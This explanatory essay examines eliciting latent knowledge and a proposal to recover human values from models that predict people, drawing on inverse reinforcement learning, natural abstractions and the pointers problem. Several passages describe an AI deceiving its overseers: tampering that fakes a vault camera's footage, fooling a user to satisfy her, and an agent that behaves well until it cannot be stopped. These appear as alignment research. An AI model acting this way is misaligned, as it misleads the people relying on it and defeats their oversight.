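# Eliciting latent knowledge as a way to recover human values from models that predict human behaviour

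## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to report truthfully what it has computed but does not show in its output, when people cannot check the answers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, posed the problem under that name in 2021. One very ambitious suggestion is to apply a solution to a model that predicts human behaviour well, extract whatever it represents about what people want, and make that the goal of another AI system.

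### A model that predicts one person

Suppose a company trains a model only to predict what a woman named Ines will do next, using five years of her purchases, messages and choices between trains, flats and jobs. The model becomes very good at this. It predicts that she will leave a pair of running shoes in her online basket for three weeks and buy them on the evening her brother writes to her about a race. It also predicts that she will turn down a better-paid job in another city, and roughly how she will word the refusal. A table of her past habits could not predict the refusal, because nobody has offered her such a job before. The simplest way for the model to get it right seems to be to represent, somewhere in its internal numbers, that she wants to live near her brother. That want appears in none of its outputs, which are only predictions of what she will do and write.

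A *predictor* is a model trained only to predict observations, which here include what people say and do. Its *latent knowledge* is the information it uses to make predictions but does not state in its output.

Nobody has yet built a predictor this good for a single person. The closest thing is the "digital twin", which *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes as a system built from one individual's real responses and meant to answer new questions as that individual would. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) collects some of the better-known results. In 2024, Park and colleagues built agents from interviews and surveys. These agents reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, 86% as often as the people reproduced their own when asked again. Twins built on Twin-2K-500, a dataset with more than 500 responses per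 person, reached 71.7% accuracy, about 88% of the corresponding human benchmark.

These percentages make the twins look more accurate than they are. A Columbia Business School team gave the language model GPT-4.1 about 128,000 characters of information on each of 1,784 people from Twin-2K-500, then asked the people and their twins 164 new questions. According to InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026), the twins scored 0.748 out of 1 for accuracy. The same model scored 0.746 with only 14 demographic facts about each person and 0.734 with no personal information, while random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between a twin's answers and those of the person it modelled was 0.197. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reported that twins do not yet replicate the views of the individuals they model.

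So a model can score high on prediction while representing almost nothing about what this particular person wants. The idea that good prediction *requires* a representation of wants applies to predictors far more capable than these, or perhaps to predictors of people in general rather than of one person. Researchers also train models on many people at once. *Synthetic Personalities* mentions a version of the open language model Llama 3.1 trained further on 10 million choices by more than 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments.

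### Utility functions, and how to infer one from behaviour

"What Ines wants" has to be put in a definite form before a machine can use it as a goal. That form is usually a *utility function*, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action, with higher numbers for better ones. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by trial and error to get as high a score as possible, mostly call it a reward function. It is easy to write down for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), but not for most things people care about. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, for which reinforcement learning offers no guidance on what the reward should be.

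The standard mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states *s*, a set of actions *a*, a reward *r(s, a)*, probabilities *p(s′ | s, a)* for the state that follows, and a discount factor *β* between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy *π* is a rule for choosing actions, and its value from a starting state *s* is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

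$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s, a_0) + \beta\, r(s_1, a_1) + \beta^2\, r(s_2, a_2) + \dots \right]$$

where *π* picks each action and *s₁*, *s₂* and so on are the states that follow.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from *r* and looks for the policy with the highest value. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) runs the other way. It starts from observed behaviour, assumes that the behaviour is at least roughly the best available, and looks for an *r* that would explain it. Since real people are not perfectly consistent, common versions of the method let choices be noisy. The probability that a person takes action *a* in state *s* is then

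$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

where *Q(s, a)* is the value of taking *a* now and carrying on in the same manner afterwards. Better actions are more likely, worse ones still happen, and the researcher picks the reward function under which the recorded choices come out most probable.

Researchers estimate a reward function instead of simply copying behaviour because it can help predict choices in situations that the records do not cover. Rawat and Rust give the example of the Danish tax on new cars, which has long been among the highest in the world and has hardly varied. Economists could not predict from past behaviour alone what Danes would do under a lower tax. A team led by Gillingham used car owners' choices under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then computed how owners with the same preferences would behave under other rates. In the largest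 published use of IRL, researchers estimated a route preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million Google Maps trips. The function covers trade-offs between traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and recommendations based on it improved global route quality by 16 to 24%.

Ng and Russell (2000) introduced the method in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and named "degeneracy" as its key issue, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is always one of them, since no action is then better than any other. To choose among these functions, they used a heuristic favouring rewards that most clearly distinguish the observed policy from its alternatives. Later work has shown that the problem is worse when the observed person may also make mistakes, because behaviour alone does not then determine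 what the person values.

### The diamond in the vault

ARC's own illustration of latent knowledge is about security rather than values. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the actuators, so an AI system operates them. The system contains a predictor that takes in the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. The system searches through many action sequences, scores the predicted footage by how good it would look to a human, and carries out the sequence that scores best. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might end with a thief taking the diamond and the camera showing a fake, and the owner would approve because the predicted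 footage would still appear to show the diamond.

That prediction is correct, since the camera will show a diamond, but the predictor could hardly have reached it without modelling the theft and the tampering. Christiano and colleagues do not formally define the "knowledge" involved, but they list some signs of a clear case, including that a feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the tampering and that the model predicts better because of it. They propose adding a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Trainers can mark its answers only where they know the truth. On those questions, a reporter that gives the answer a human judge would believe does just as well as one that translates what the predictor has computed.

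*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) treats a variable as latent for someone who does not observe it directly. The knowledge worth eliciting concerns variables that are latent for the people questioning the AI, whether or not the AI observes them. One of the paper's examples is Neptune. Astronomers inferred the planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and it stayed latent for all of them until Johann Gottfried Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846, about one degree from its calculated position.

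What Ines wants is latent for the company in this sense. Somebody could in principle walk into the vault and look at the pedestal, and Galle could point a telescope at the sky, but nobody can observe a want directly. The company can ask Ines, but her reply is one more piece of behaviour for the model to predict, and she may be mistaken about herself or be saying what sounds good.

### Marks's three steps

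Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, brought these ideas together in a short post in April 2022. He claimed no originality and credited the ideas to ARC's report. He started from an older family of plans, which he calls "value learning". These plans have an AI system learn human values, then use the learned values as the utility function of a reinforcement learning agent. IRL is the best-known way to try to learn those values.

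Marks noticed that a highly capable agent built this way would contain human values twice, once in its utility function, where the designers put them, and again in its world model. The world model predicts how the world will respond to the agent's actions, and an agent acting among people has to predict people. Marks thinks this holds even for agents without a separate world model, because if they reliably pick actions that get results, some model of the world must be implicit in what they have learned.

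The copy in the utility function is also harder to make than the copy in the world model. For the world model, a trainer needs only a record of what happened and a loss that measures each prediction's error. For the utility function, the trainer has to devise a family of functions rich enough to contain human values, then fit its parameters so that the result captures values and nothing else. Similarly, Rawat and Rust point out that IRL has to assume that behaviour is rational, while a model that only imitates behaviour does not. The Google Maps work shows that a trainer can fit a very rich reward function for routes, where the states are places on a road network and the actions are turns, but nobody has a comparable representation of the things a person might care about.

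So why build the hard copy at all, if the easy one comes free with prediction? Marks's plan is to train a predictor good enough that it must have a model of human values inside it, and then:

1. elicit its latent knowledge of what people really want;
2. repackage that knowledge as a utility function;
3. give the utility function to a reinforcement learning agent.

He does not recommend this plan. In the same post he calls it "kinda insane" because it requires extracting something as complicated and vaguely bounded as human values. In the discussion that followed, he said he did not expect it to work and that eliciting arbitrary knowledge was probably impossible. He described the plan to show what ELK is for. A capable predictor already contains knowledge relevant to safety, but without a way to extract it, that knowledge only improves predictions.

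Marks also argues that anyone who is very optimistic about ELK should be fairly optimistic about outer alignment, the task of finding an objective that reflects human values. ARC aims to get truthful answers to plain questions, such as whether anyone has tampered with the sensors, and those answers might keep people safe for a while. Each further question that a reporter can answer truthfully, and each better idea for turning answers into a utility function, brings this stopgap closer to the full plan. Marks limits the claim to outer alignment, which excludes questions such as whether an agent can explore safely while it learns and whether it will keep pursuing the objective in situations unlike its training.

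### What the steps take for granted

All the steps require a predictor that already contains human values, which Marks flags as an assumption. He gives two reasons a reader might reject it. The first is that human values may not really exist. People may run on short-term heuristics and give incoherent answers when asked whether a described world is good or bad. A perfect predictor of Ines would then contain her heuristics, and there would be nothing further to elicit. The second is that values may exist but not show in behaviour, so that finding them would take a detailed understanding of the brain. Training a system to predict behaviour might never require that understanding.

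The two doubts call for different evidence. Finding only a patchwork of situational rules inside a predictor would support the first doubt but not settle it, since the model might be a poor one (the Columbia twins, for example, barely improved on a demographic sketch). The second doubt is harder to test, because a predictor could forecast every observable act correctly and still lack what the doubter says is missing.

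Step 1 assumes that a reporter could give a true answer to "What does Ines want?" In Friedl and colleagues' formal version of ELK, a question asks for the value of one variable in a causal model of the environment. "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" is a question of this kind. The question about Ines is too, but only if her wants are something like a variable, distinct from her beliefs, habits and slips.

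ARC deliberately avoids such questions. It restricts itself to *narrow elicitation*, meaning questions that people already understand and that have an unambiguous answer. Christiano and colleagues list the complexity and incoherence of human values first among the topics that ELK does not engage with, and they call the question of how good an action's consequences are "way outside the scope". They argue that people would need concepts they do not yet have to judge a distant future, for example to decide whether some alien form of life matters morally. They also think narrow answers may be enough, because people whom AI systems keep safe can work out later what they want. Marks's first step requires answers to the questions that ARC tries to postpone.

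Even if the question is well posed, the reporter has to answer it truthfully. Christiano put the chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case, whatever form the predictor's internal workings take, at perhaps 50%. Friedl and colleagues have since proved that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on a system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even when all the feedback is correct. The theorem does not rule out methods that usually work, or methods that examine the network's internal workings. Much current work takes the latter approach. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites LatentQA and Activation Oracles, which train a decoder, similar to ELK's reporter, to interpret a model's internal activations. ARC now looks for mechanistic explanations of how networks produce their behaviour, which its executive director calls "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

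For step 2, the elicited answers must fit into a single function. If Ines prefers the coast to the city, the city to the mountains, and the mountains to the coast, no assignment of numbers can represent her preferences. The function must also cover situations nobody asked about, many of which a capable agent will reach. The plan concerns human values, but Ines is one person, so somebody has to decide how to combine her wants with everyone else's. An appendix to ARC's report discusses building a utility function from narrow answers alone, through a long chain of people who each choose whom to trust next. Marks found the idea pretty crazy but not obviously impossible.

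Step 3 assumes that an agent trained on the right utility function will end up pursuing it, and readers of Marks's post challenged this assumption first. Learned reward functions often fail in unfamiliar situations, but Marks argued that one extracted from the world model should stay accurate as long as the model keeps predicting people well. This doesn't answer the objection that the agent may learn the wrong goal even when the reward function is correct. In experiments with the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, which was at the end of the level during training. When the coin was moved, the agent still ran to the end of the level.

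Marks said he had not fully appreciated this, and suggested never ending the agent's training, so that the reward could keep correcting it. His critic agreed that this would help a good deal, but not against an agent that behaves well until it can no longer be stopped. If the reward depended only on results, such an agent would earn full reward up to that point. Christiano and colleagues concede that their own scheme has the same gap, because its final step may produce a system that behaves well in training and catastrophically after deployment. They hope the techniques that make a reporter honest would also work here, since both problems require training to favour an honest system over another that scores equally well.

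## Where values would sit inside a model that predicts people

Marks's plan works only if a reporter can find Ines's wants inside the predictor. This requires some identifiable part of the predictor to represent her wants separately from her beliefs, habits and mistakes. That part, if it exists, is the predictor's *value component*.

### A simulation of every molecule

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), written before ARC posed ELK, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth starts with an extreme predictor, a computer that simulates every molecule in some group of people. If Ines were one of them, the simulation would predict all her choices correctly, and her values would in one sense be fully present in it, just as they are in her. But nobody could give those values to another machine as a goal, because the simulation lists only where molecules are and how they move. Someone would still have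 to specify which arrangements of molecules amount to wanting to live near her brother. Wentworth calls this specification the *embedding* of values in the model, and he thinks finding it is the hard part.

Even if Marks is right to assume that a good enough predictor contains human values, those values may be hard to recover. Ines's brain contains her values too, but no surgeon can read what she wants from it. The plan works only if the values are embedded simply enough for a reporter or a researcher to pick them out without first working out what wanting is in terms of molecules.

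### From trees to values

Wentworth thinks real networks probably will have a simple embedding of human values, and he uses trees as an example to argue for this. A molecular simulation of a forest has no variable for "tree", but neural networks trained only to predict often have a single neuron, or a direction in their activation space, that responds to trees. This happens across many network designs and datasets, so Wentworth looks for the explanation in trees themselves rather than in any particular network.

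His explanation is that "tree" is a *natural abstraction*, a concept that many different learners would form because it summarises the information relevant at a distance. The exact position of a molecule in an oak makes no predictable difference a mile away, because noise in between wipes out its effect. But an observer who knows that the tree is an oak can infer something about other oaks a mile away. A summary counts as natural if it keeps all the information that is relevant far away and doesn't depend much on the exact distance chosen. A molecular simulation doesn't need such summaries because it keeps track of everything, but a network with limited capacity does, so it has good reason to compute and use them.

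"Human" is a natural abstraction for the same reason, since it summarises what one human reveals about others far away. Values are a property of humans rather than objects themselves, much as a branching pattern is a property of trees. Wentworth expects the information in the concept "human" to split roughly into components, and values to be one of them. He anticipates the objection that human values are a jumble of rules of thumb that evolution happened to favour, and answers that a tree is a jumble too, and that a concept can be natural even if the mechanism behind it is messy.

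He estimated a chance of about 70% that a broad class of systems trained to predict, including neural networks, would end up with a simple embedding of human values. If they did, he gave only a 10 to 20% chance that people would get an aligned AI more or less by accident, by training on noisy data about what humans want. That makes the chance of both happening about 10%.

The step from humans to their values seems the weakest. A network that predicts Ines needs information about whatever affects her later behaviour, including her income, her habits and her beliefs about trains as well as her wants. Nothing in the argument shows that the network will separate her wants from the rest as a philosopher would. It can predict that she will buy a ticket to her brother's town if it knows that she visits him every other Friday, whether she goes out of love, duty or routine. With trees, by contrast,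 researchers had found the neurons before anyone had a theory of why they should be there.

Wentworth has since become more careful about this step. Replying to a summary of his view, he said he was confident in a claim about the *inputs* to human values, meaning the things people care about. He raised his probability for that claim to at least 85%, but was less sure that values themselves are a natural abstraction, mainly because they differ so much between cultures. This is narrower than the claim most readers would have taken from the original post, which refers to an embedding of "human values". Under the narrower claim, a predictor would probably have simple representations of Ines's brother, his health and the distance between two towns, but might not have one of how much each matters to her.

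He also worried that researchers might not recognise the embedding if they found it, because they don't know its "type signature", a programming term for the kind of input a function takes and the kind of output it gives. A want could be a number attached to outcomes, a ranking of options, a set of urges that particular situations trigger, or partly a procedure for changing one's mind. Someone searching a network for a number that rises when things go well for Ines could miss the other forms. Wentworth thinks human values are probably not a utility function, but Marks's second step has to produce one.

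The argument is also in some tension with the plan. Networks use natural abstractions because they lack the capacity to track everything, so the argument is most convincing for predictors of moderate power, but Marks wants the best predictor available. Wentworth doesn't expect any real system to have nearly enough capacity to do without abstractions, at least for the foreseeable future. Even so, the concepts may be arranged differently in a stronger predictor than in the one a reporter was trained on.

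### Do different networks form the same concepts?

If natural abstractions exist, networks with different designs and training should end up representing the world in similar ways. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that they do, even when one network learns from images and another from text, and that the similarity grows as networks become more capable. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Much of the later work has tried to establish what exactly the networks have in common.

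A common test gives two networks matched inputs, such as pictures to one and sentences describing them to the other. For each item, it lists the *k* items that each network represents most similarly, called its nearest neighbours, and measures how much the two lists overlap. Other tests compare the whole pattern of similarities at once. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that wider networks score higher on these global tests even when their representations are unrelated. Deeper networks do too, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Width inflates neighbour overlap much less. With 1,000 items and ten neighbours each, two unrelated representations would share about 1% of neighbours by chance.

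To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled the items so that pictures no longer matched their sentences, recomputed the scores, and counted only the similarity above the level in the shuffled data. The global trend largely disappeared. There was still agreement about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart they are.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objected that this comparison had changed both the scale and the kind of agreement at once. They built a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, it joins all the items into one tree using the shortest possible links, then counts the links that the two trees share. After the same correction, networks agreed on these links too, and more capable networks generally agreed more. When the test also required the links to have similar lengths, agreement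 fell at both scales and the trend with capability flattened. So networks agree beyond local neighbourhoods, but mostly about which things go together.

That is decent evidence for concepts like "tree", but weaker evidence for a value component. Two networks can agree on which concepts are close together but differ on the distances between them. For example, both might place "living near my brother" close to "seeing family often" and still represent very different trade-offs between family and salary. None of these experiments measured trade-offs.

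*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is more discouraging. It reports that language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters represent their inputs in similar ways, but do not share the computation that turns those representations into decisions. The representations were most similar on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Part of the similarity came from the models' common design, since models with random, untrained weights scored 0.864 on a standard similarity measure and trained ones 0.612. If values are part of how a person gets from perception to action, a network's model of them may belong to the kind of computation that differs between networks. This is only an analogy, because the experiment studied how the models made their own decisions, not how they modelled people's decisions.

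Two networks can have similar internal structure without representing the same thing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes this objection to the Platonic hypothesis, arguing that without some criterion for what a representation is *of*, researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for a representation. For example, two networks could have matching internal features that track smiling faces, and a researcher could wrongly label both "happiness".

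A reporter has to translate into human concepts, and people may not all have the same ones. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) recovers a shared representational space directly from different people's brain data, without using an AI model's features as an intermediary. This gives some support to the idea that there is a common set of human concepts to translate into, but people who represent things the same way can still want very different things.

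### Values refer to things in a person's own model

Even if the predictor has simple representations of most things people care about, a further difficulty remains (Wentworth, *The Pointers Problem*, 2020). People mostly care about things that even they don't observe directly. These are latent variables in the person's model of the world, not the predictor's.

He makes the point with an idealised person who is perfectly rational. She has a world model *M* containing variables *X*, and she chooses the action

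$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{M}\left[\,u(X) \mid \text{do}(a)\,\right]$$

which means the action *a* that gives the highest expected value of *u(X)*, where she works out the expectation from her own model. The "do" marks that she considers what would happen if she took the action. Most of the variables in *X* are things like trees, illnesses and other people's moods. Light reaching her eyes is evidence about them, but her utility *u* depends on the things themselves.

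Suppose Ines's friend Tomas has moved abroad. She wants him to be well, so let *X* be 1 if he is well and 0 otherwise, and let *u(X) = X*. She knows about him only from his letters and from mutual friends. She could pay for a treatment that would help him, though he would complain about it in his letters, or she could ask the friends to tell her only good news.

| What Ines does | Chance that Tomas is well | Chance that she hears only good news |
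|---|---|---|
| Pays for the treatment | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Asks friends for good news only | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Her expected utility is 0.9 if she pays and 0.8 if she asks for good news, so she pays. An AI that had learned "Ines likes good news about Tomas" would rank asking for good news above paying. An AI that tried to maximise her *estimate* of how Tomas is doing would do the same if she forgot she had asked for the filter. To help her, the AI has to act on *X*, which is defined only inside her model.

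In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. In some of them a genocide is under way in a distant country, but most of the pictures don't show it. She ranks a world low only when she sees mass graves, usually in a picture of a news broadcast. The AI concludes that she wants mass killings kept out of the news.

More data about Ines might not pin down her values, even if the record of her behaviour were perfect and she never made a mistake, because her behaviour depends only on her estimates and on the things she can affect. For example, she may care about the happiness of people she will never meet, but her choices don't reveal this because they don't change how those people fare. She need not even have thought about them, since a rational person only has to work out how *u* changes with the things her action influences.

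### When the predictor has no such variable

Wentworth's hardest case is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. Suppose Ines's grandmother leaves food out at night so that the ghosts of her parents will be content. She wants them to actually be content, not just to believe that they are. A model that predicts her well will somehow represent her belief, since otherwise it could not predict that she leaves plates on the windowsill. But there are no ghosts in its model of the house, which contains only a plate, a draught and a cat.

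Suppose a reporter must say whether the ghosts are content. If it answers from the grandmother's model, it will say yes whenever she would think so, and an AI that acts on its answers can satisfy her by fooling her. If it answers from the predictor's model of the world, the question has no answer, and her utility function is missing an input. Wentworth describes this as a dilemma in which the AI can use her model and be wrong about the world, or use a better model in which the things she values may not be defined.

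Readers of his post have replied that a gap like this may not matter much. Most of what the grandmother wants, such as her family's safety, doesn't depend on ghosts, so the AI can treat the ghosts as non-existent, drop the part of her values that concerns them and keep the rest. This works as long as little else she values depends on the mistaken belief. If she explains honesty, hard work and loyalty to her family by what her ancestors' ghosts would think, nobody can drop the ghosts without deciding what happens to those values, and she might not trust her own first reaction to learning the truth.

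Depression is a more ordinary example from the same discussion. Many psychologists think it is a set of problems, such as low mood, poor sleep and loss of interest, that reinforce one another and have no single cause, though people speak of it as one condition that causes them all. An AI that tracked all the links between these problems might have no variable for depression and still be far better placed than its users to relieve it. It would be silly to say in that case that the thing people care about doesn't exist. One suggestion is that the AI should use whatever model its users would regard as tracking depression better than their own, much as a patient may trust a psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed she is over her own. That seems right for depression, but it is less clear what it would mean to track the contentment of ghosts better than the grandmother does.

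### Translating one model into the other

Christiano and colleagues regard the pointers problem as essentially the same as one they call *ontology identification*. An ontology is the set of things and variables a mind or model uses to describe the world. Ontology identification is the part of ELK that remains if the predictor reasons with a tidy probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one, so the main task is to find the correspondence.

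*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes both the predictor's model and the person's as networks of linked variables, where each human variable is expected to be a function of some of the predictor's. Suppose a person has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor may instead have a variable for each point in space that records what is there. To translate, a reporter could search the points until it finds the diamond, check which of the person's categories that point falls under, and answer with that category. A reporter that answers every question this way, by translating what the predictor knows into human concepts, is a *direct translator*.

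In a footnote, they concede that they have "no precise way to specify what these functions should do", or even a reason to expect them to exist. Their intuition is that both models predict well because each corresponds to reality, so a translation could go from the predictor's variables to reality, and from there to the human's variables. They don't need a general answer for their own research, because they look for situations where a training method clearly fails and can choose ones where the right translation is obvious. One example is set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The humans in it see only rough counts of live cells and think in terms of objects that drift or flicker, while the predictor tracks every cell. Each object is a particular pattern of cells, so nobody could dispute what a correct translation is.

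Nobody can say what pattern to look for in the case of Ines's wants, and one of the mismatches they describe would be especially awkward here. A predictor might forecast human affairs from "alien principles about memes and sociology" that don't refer to individuals' beliefs or preferences. It would still have to predict what individuals say, so in some sense it would contain the information, but none of its variables would correspond to what Ines wants. They worry most about a messier case, in which the predictor's internal workings are not recognisable as abstractions at all. They point out that large language models already contain some structures that people recognise and many that people don't.

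Translation can work even when the human concept is defective. Suppose people falsely believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and ten guests fall ill after a party. Christiano and colleagues would want a reporter to say that miasma was present, because something real links the ten cases and plays the part that miasma plays in the human model. If someone had poisoned each guest instead, the reporter should say there was no miasma, because the same pattern of illness would have come about in another way.

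But the method goes wrong for the grandmother. Suppose she takes the creaking of the stairs at night as a sign that the ghosts are at home, when a draught is causing it. The reasoning that worked for miasma would identify the ghosts with the draught, so the AI should make sure there is a draught. This translation would preserve her predictions about the stairs but nothing she cares about. The problem doesn't arise with miasma because people wanted to avoid the illness and had no attachment to the bad air.

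### When a translation must exist

Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell have since worked out conditions under which part of the gap in ARC's footnote closes. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell consider two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X₁* and *X₂*, but may use quite different latent variables to do so. Each one's latent variable has to explain everything that the two parts have in common. When can Alice be sure that hers, Λ, is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is? They prove that she can be sure exactly when Λ meets two conditions:

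$$X_1 \perp X_2 \mid \Lambda \quad \text{(mediation)} \qquad\qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0 \quad \text{(redundancy)}$$

Mediation means that once she knows Λ, she can learn nothing more about one part of the world from the other. Redundancy means that either part alone determines Λ, since *H* measures the uncertainty that remains. The temperature of a gas nearly meets both conditions. Any sizeable portion of the gas gives the same reading, and given the temperature, the detailed motions in two distant portions are unrelated.

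The proof runs in both directions. If Alice can read Λ off *X₁* alone and off *X₂* alone, then the two parts share Λ. Bob's variable accounts for everything they share, so it must contain Λ. Conversely, Bob could use either *X₁* or *X₂* itself as his latent variable, and Alice's guarantee covers both choices only if each of them determines Λ.

The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell imagine flipping a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then 1,000 times more, and noting the majority side, heads or tails, in each batch. The two majorities nearly always match unless the coin is close to fair. On average, someone who has seen one batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, compared with one bit for a single fair flip. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

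This fits Wentworth's later view that the argument is stronger for the inputs to values than for values themselves. Suppose the two parts of the world are Tomas's conversations with Ines in March and in April. If he has a serious illness that either conversation would reveal, then any predictor that accounts for what the conversations have in common must represent the illness in some form. Now suppose the two parts are Ines's own behaviour in two different years, and Λ is her wish to live near her brother. The guarantee holds only if either year's behaviour is enough to determine the wish. If a different wish, combined with different habits and mistakes, would have led her to do the same things, then her behaviour doesn't determine the wish, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a predictor will represent it.

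Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that a function exists. The function could be too complicated for anyone to find. Wentworth and Lorell note that people still have to work out which words go with which variables, and that a natural latent does not always exist. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), by a researcher who has been studying this work, says the work has too few worked examples and too much hand-waving in how it links the mathematics to real concepts. So far the clearest examples are gases, dice and coins.

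### Stretching a concept to a new case

ARC hopes that its narrow, factual questions will be enough to get the translation right, so that people can judge plans by their own values. In *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*, Robert Miles argues that this cannot work for situations far from the training data. A powerful AI may propose plans that lead to situations so strange that familiar concepts no longer clearly apply. People would then revise their concepts in ways that depend on what they value. Value-neutral questions leave out this information by design, so a reporter could learn exactly what people mean by their words now without learning how they would apply those words in such situations.

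Miles argues for this but does not prove it, and examples make the argument easiest to assess. Suppose that Ines's brother dies and a company runs a program that answers her messages just as he would have. In all the training data, brothers who answered messages were alive, so no fact about those cases separates "the person who answers like him" from "him". People would disagree about whether Ines is still in touch with her brother, depending on what they valued in a brother. Similarly, if someone replaced the atoms of the diamond one by one over many years, a dealer would probably call it the same diamond, but an owner who treasured it because her grandmother had worn it might not.

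Other concepts extend to new cases without help from our values. When Galle saw Neptune, astronomers could readily call it a planet because it plainly belonged with the planets they knew. By 2006 astronomers largely agreed on the facts about Pluto, but they settled its status by voting on which definition of "planet" to adopt. This suggests that Miles's claim holds when there are several reasonable ways to extend a concept, and fails when one clearly stands out. If Wentworth is right, natural abstractions extend as clearly as "planet" did to Neptune. But many of the concepts people care about most, such as being the same person, being free or being alive, may turn out to have several reasonable extensions, as "planet" did, once technology gets strange enough.

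A model that predicts people can predict how they would revise their concepts, so it already has the information that the factual questions leave out. But the reporter has to be trained to use that information, and training on the factual questions does not reward it for doing so. Marks's plan is also circular, because the reporter needs the right concepts to state what Ines wants, and it needs information about what she wants to extend those concepts. Trainers could perhaps extend the concepts a little at a time, checking with people at each step, but they could not finish the factual part first and add the values afterwards.

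The best reply, from ARC's own account of narrow elicitation, is to avoid stretching the concepts at all. Christiano and colleagues discuss a chair that someone secretly replaces with an identical one. Whether a gradually repaired chair is still "the same chair" may be a matter of taste, but it would be plainly false to say that the replaced chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. A reporter therefore has to say whether things look normal for the normal reason, or at least that something beyond people's understanding has happened, but it doesn't have to settle borderline cases. In the brother's case, it can leave open whether the program counts as him, as long as it doesn't tell Ines that the messages come from the man she grew up with. Christiano and colleagues add that if it ever becomes unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong.

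This is a fairly strong defence of ARC's project, though it still requires some judgement about what matters. Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the explanation if tiny machines in Bob's brain made him pick the number 7, but not if the machines made him say that Paris is the capital of France. They base this distinction on what the human's own model explains, which is mostly a factual matter. But they decide whether a reporter has failed by asking whether it hid something that *matters*, and they judge this informally, case by case.

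The reply helps Marks's plan much less, because ARC can leave strange futures for people to judge later, while a utility function for a capable agent has to score them now. These include futures that people might come to welcome, such as one in which they have greatly changed their own minds and bodies. To score such a future, the agent needs to know what still counts as Ines or her brother, and it can't learn that from answers to factual questions about the present.

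## Why behaviour does not determine values

Suppose a predictor of Ines represents everything she cares about, in terms that a reporter can translate. The reporter must still state which outcomes she wants, and the predictor's training data record only what she did. Several results show that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine what she wants without assumptions that the data cannot supply, although people infer wants from behaviour all the time.

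### The easy goal inference problem

To isolate the difficulty of inferring values from behaviour, Christiano assumes access to a lookup table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and a computer with unlimited speed and memory. The task is to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". He calls this the *easy goal inference problem* because real researchers have neither the table nor the computer, but he considers it wide open.

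Marks's predictor would at best be a compressed copy of such a table. Suppose Ines has promised her brother that she will train for a race, and has set an alarm for six. The predictor correctly forecasts that she will switch it off and go back to sleep. The table does not record whether she preferred to sleep, or preferred to run but failed to get up.

A company can ignore the difference if it only wants to imitate Ines, but not if it wants an AI that makes better decisions than she does. That AI has to depart from her behaviour where she is making a mistake and follow it everywhere else, so it needs an accurate model of her mistakes. Most models of human error in use are simple, such as those that treat mistakes as random noise around the best choice. Christiano thinks these models are good enough for driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally, but probably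 not for designing a city or running a company.

Machine learning normally improves a model by rewarding accuracy, which doesn't help here. A model in which Ines prefers sleep and a model in which she gives in to it make the same predictions about her morning and get the same score. A better criterion is also hard to find. Christiano expects that the most likely principled answer to what the human brain is optimising would be something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone hopes to learn.

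Even the standard formula for noisy choice can be interpreted in two ways. Machine learning researchers usually treat the noise as error. Economists derive the same probabilities by assuming that the person never errs but responds to things the observer cannot see, as Rawat and Rust explain. If Ines takes the slower train one evening in ten, an AI should correct her under the first interpretation but assume she had a reason under the second.

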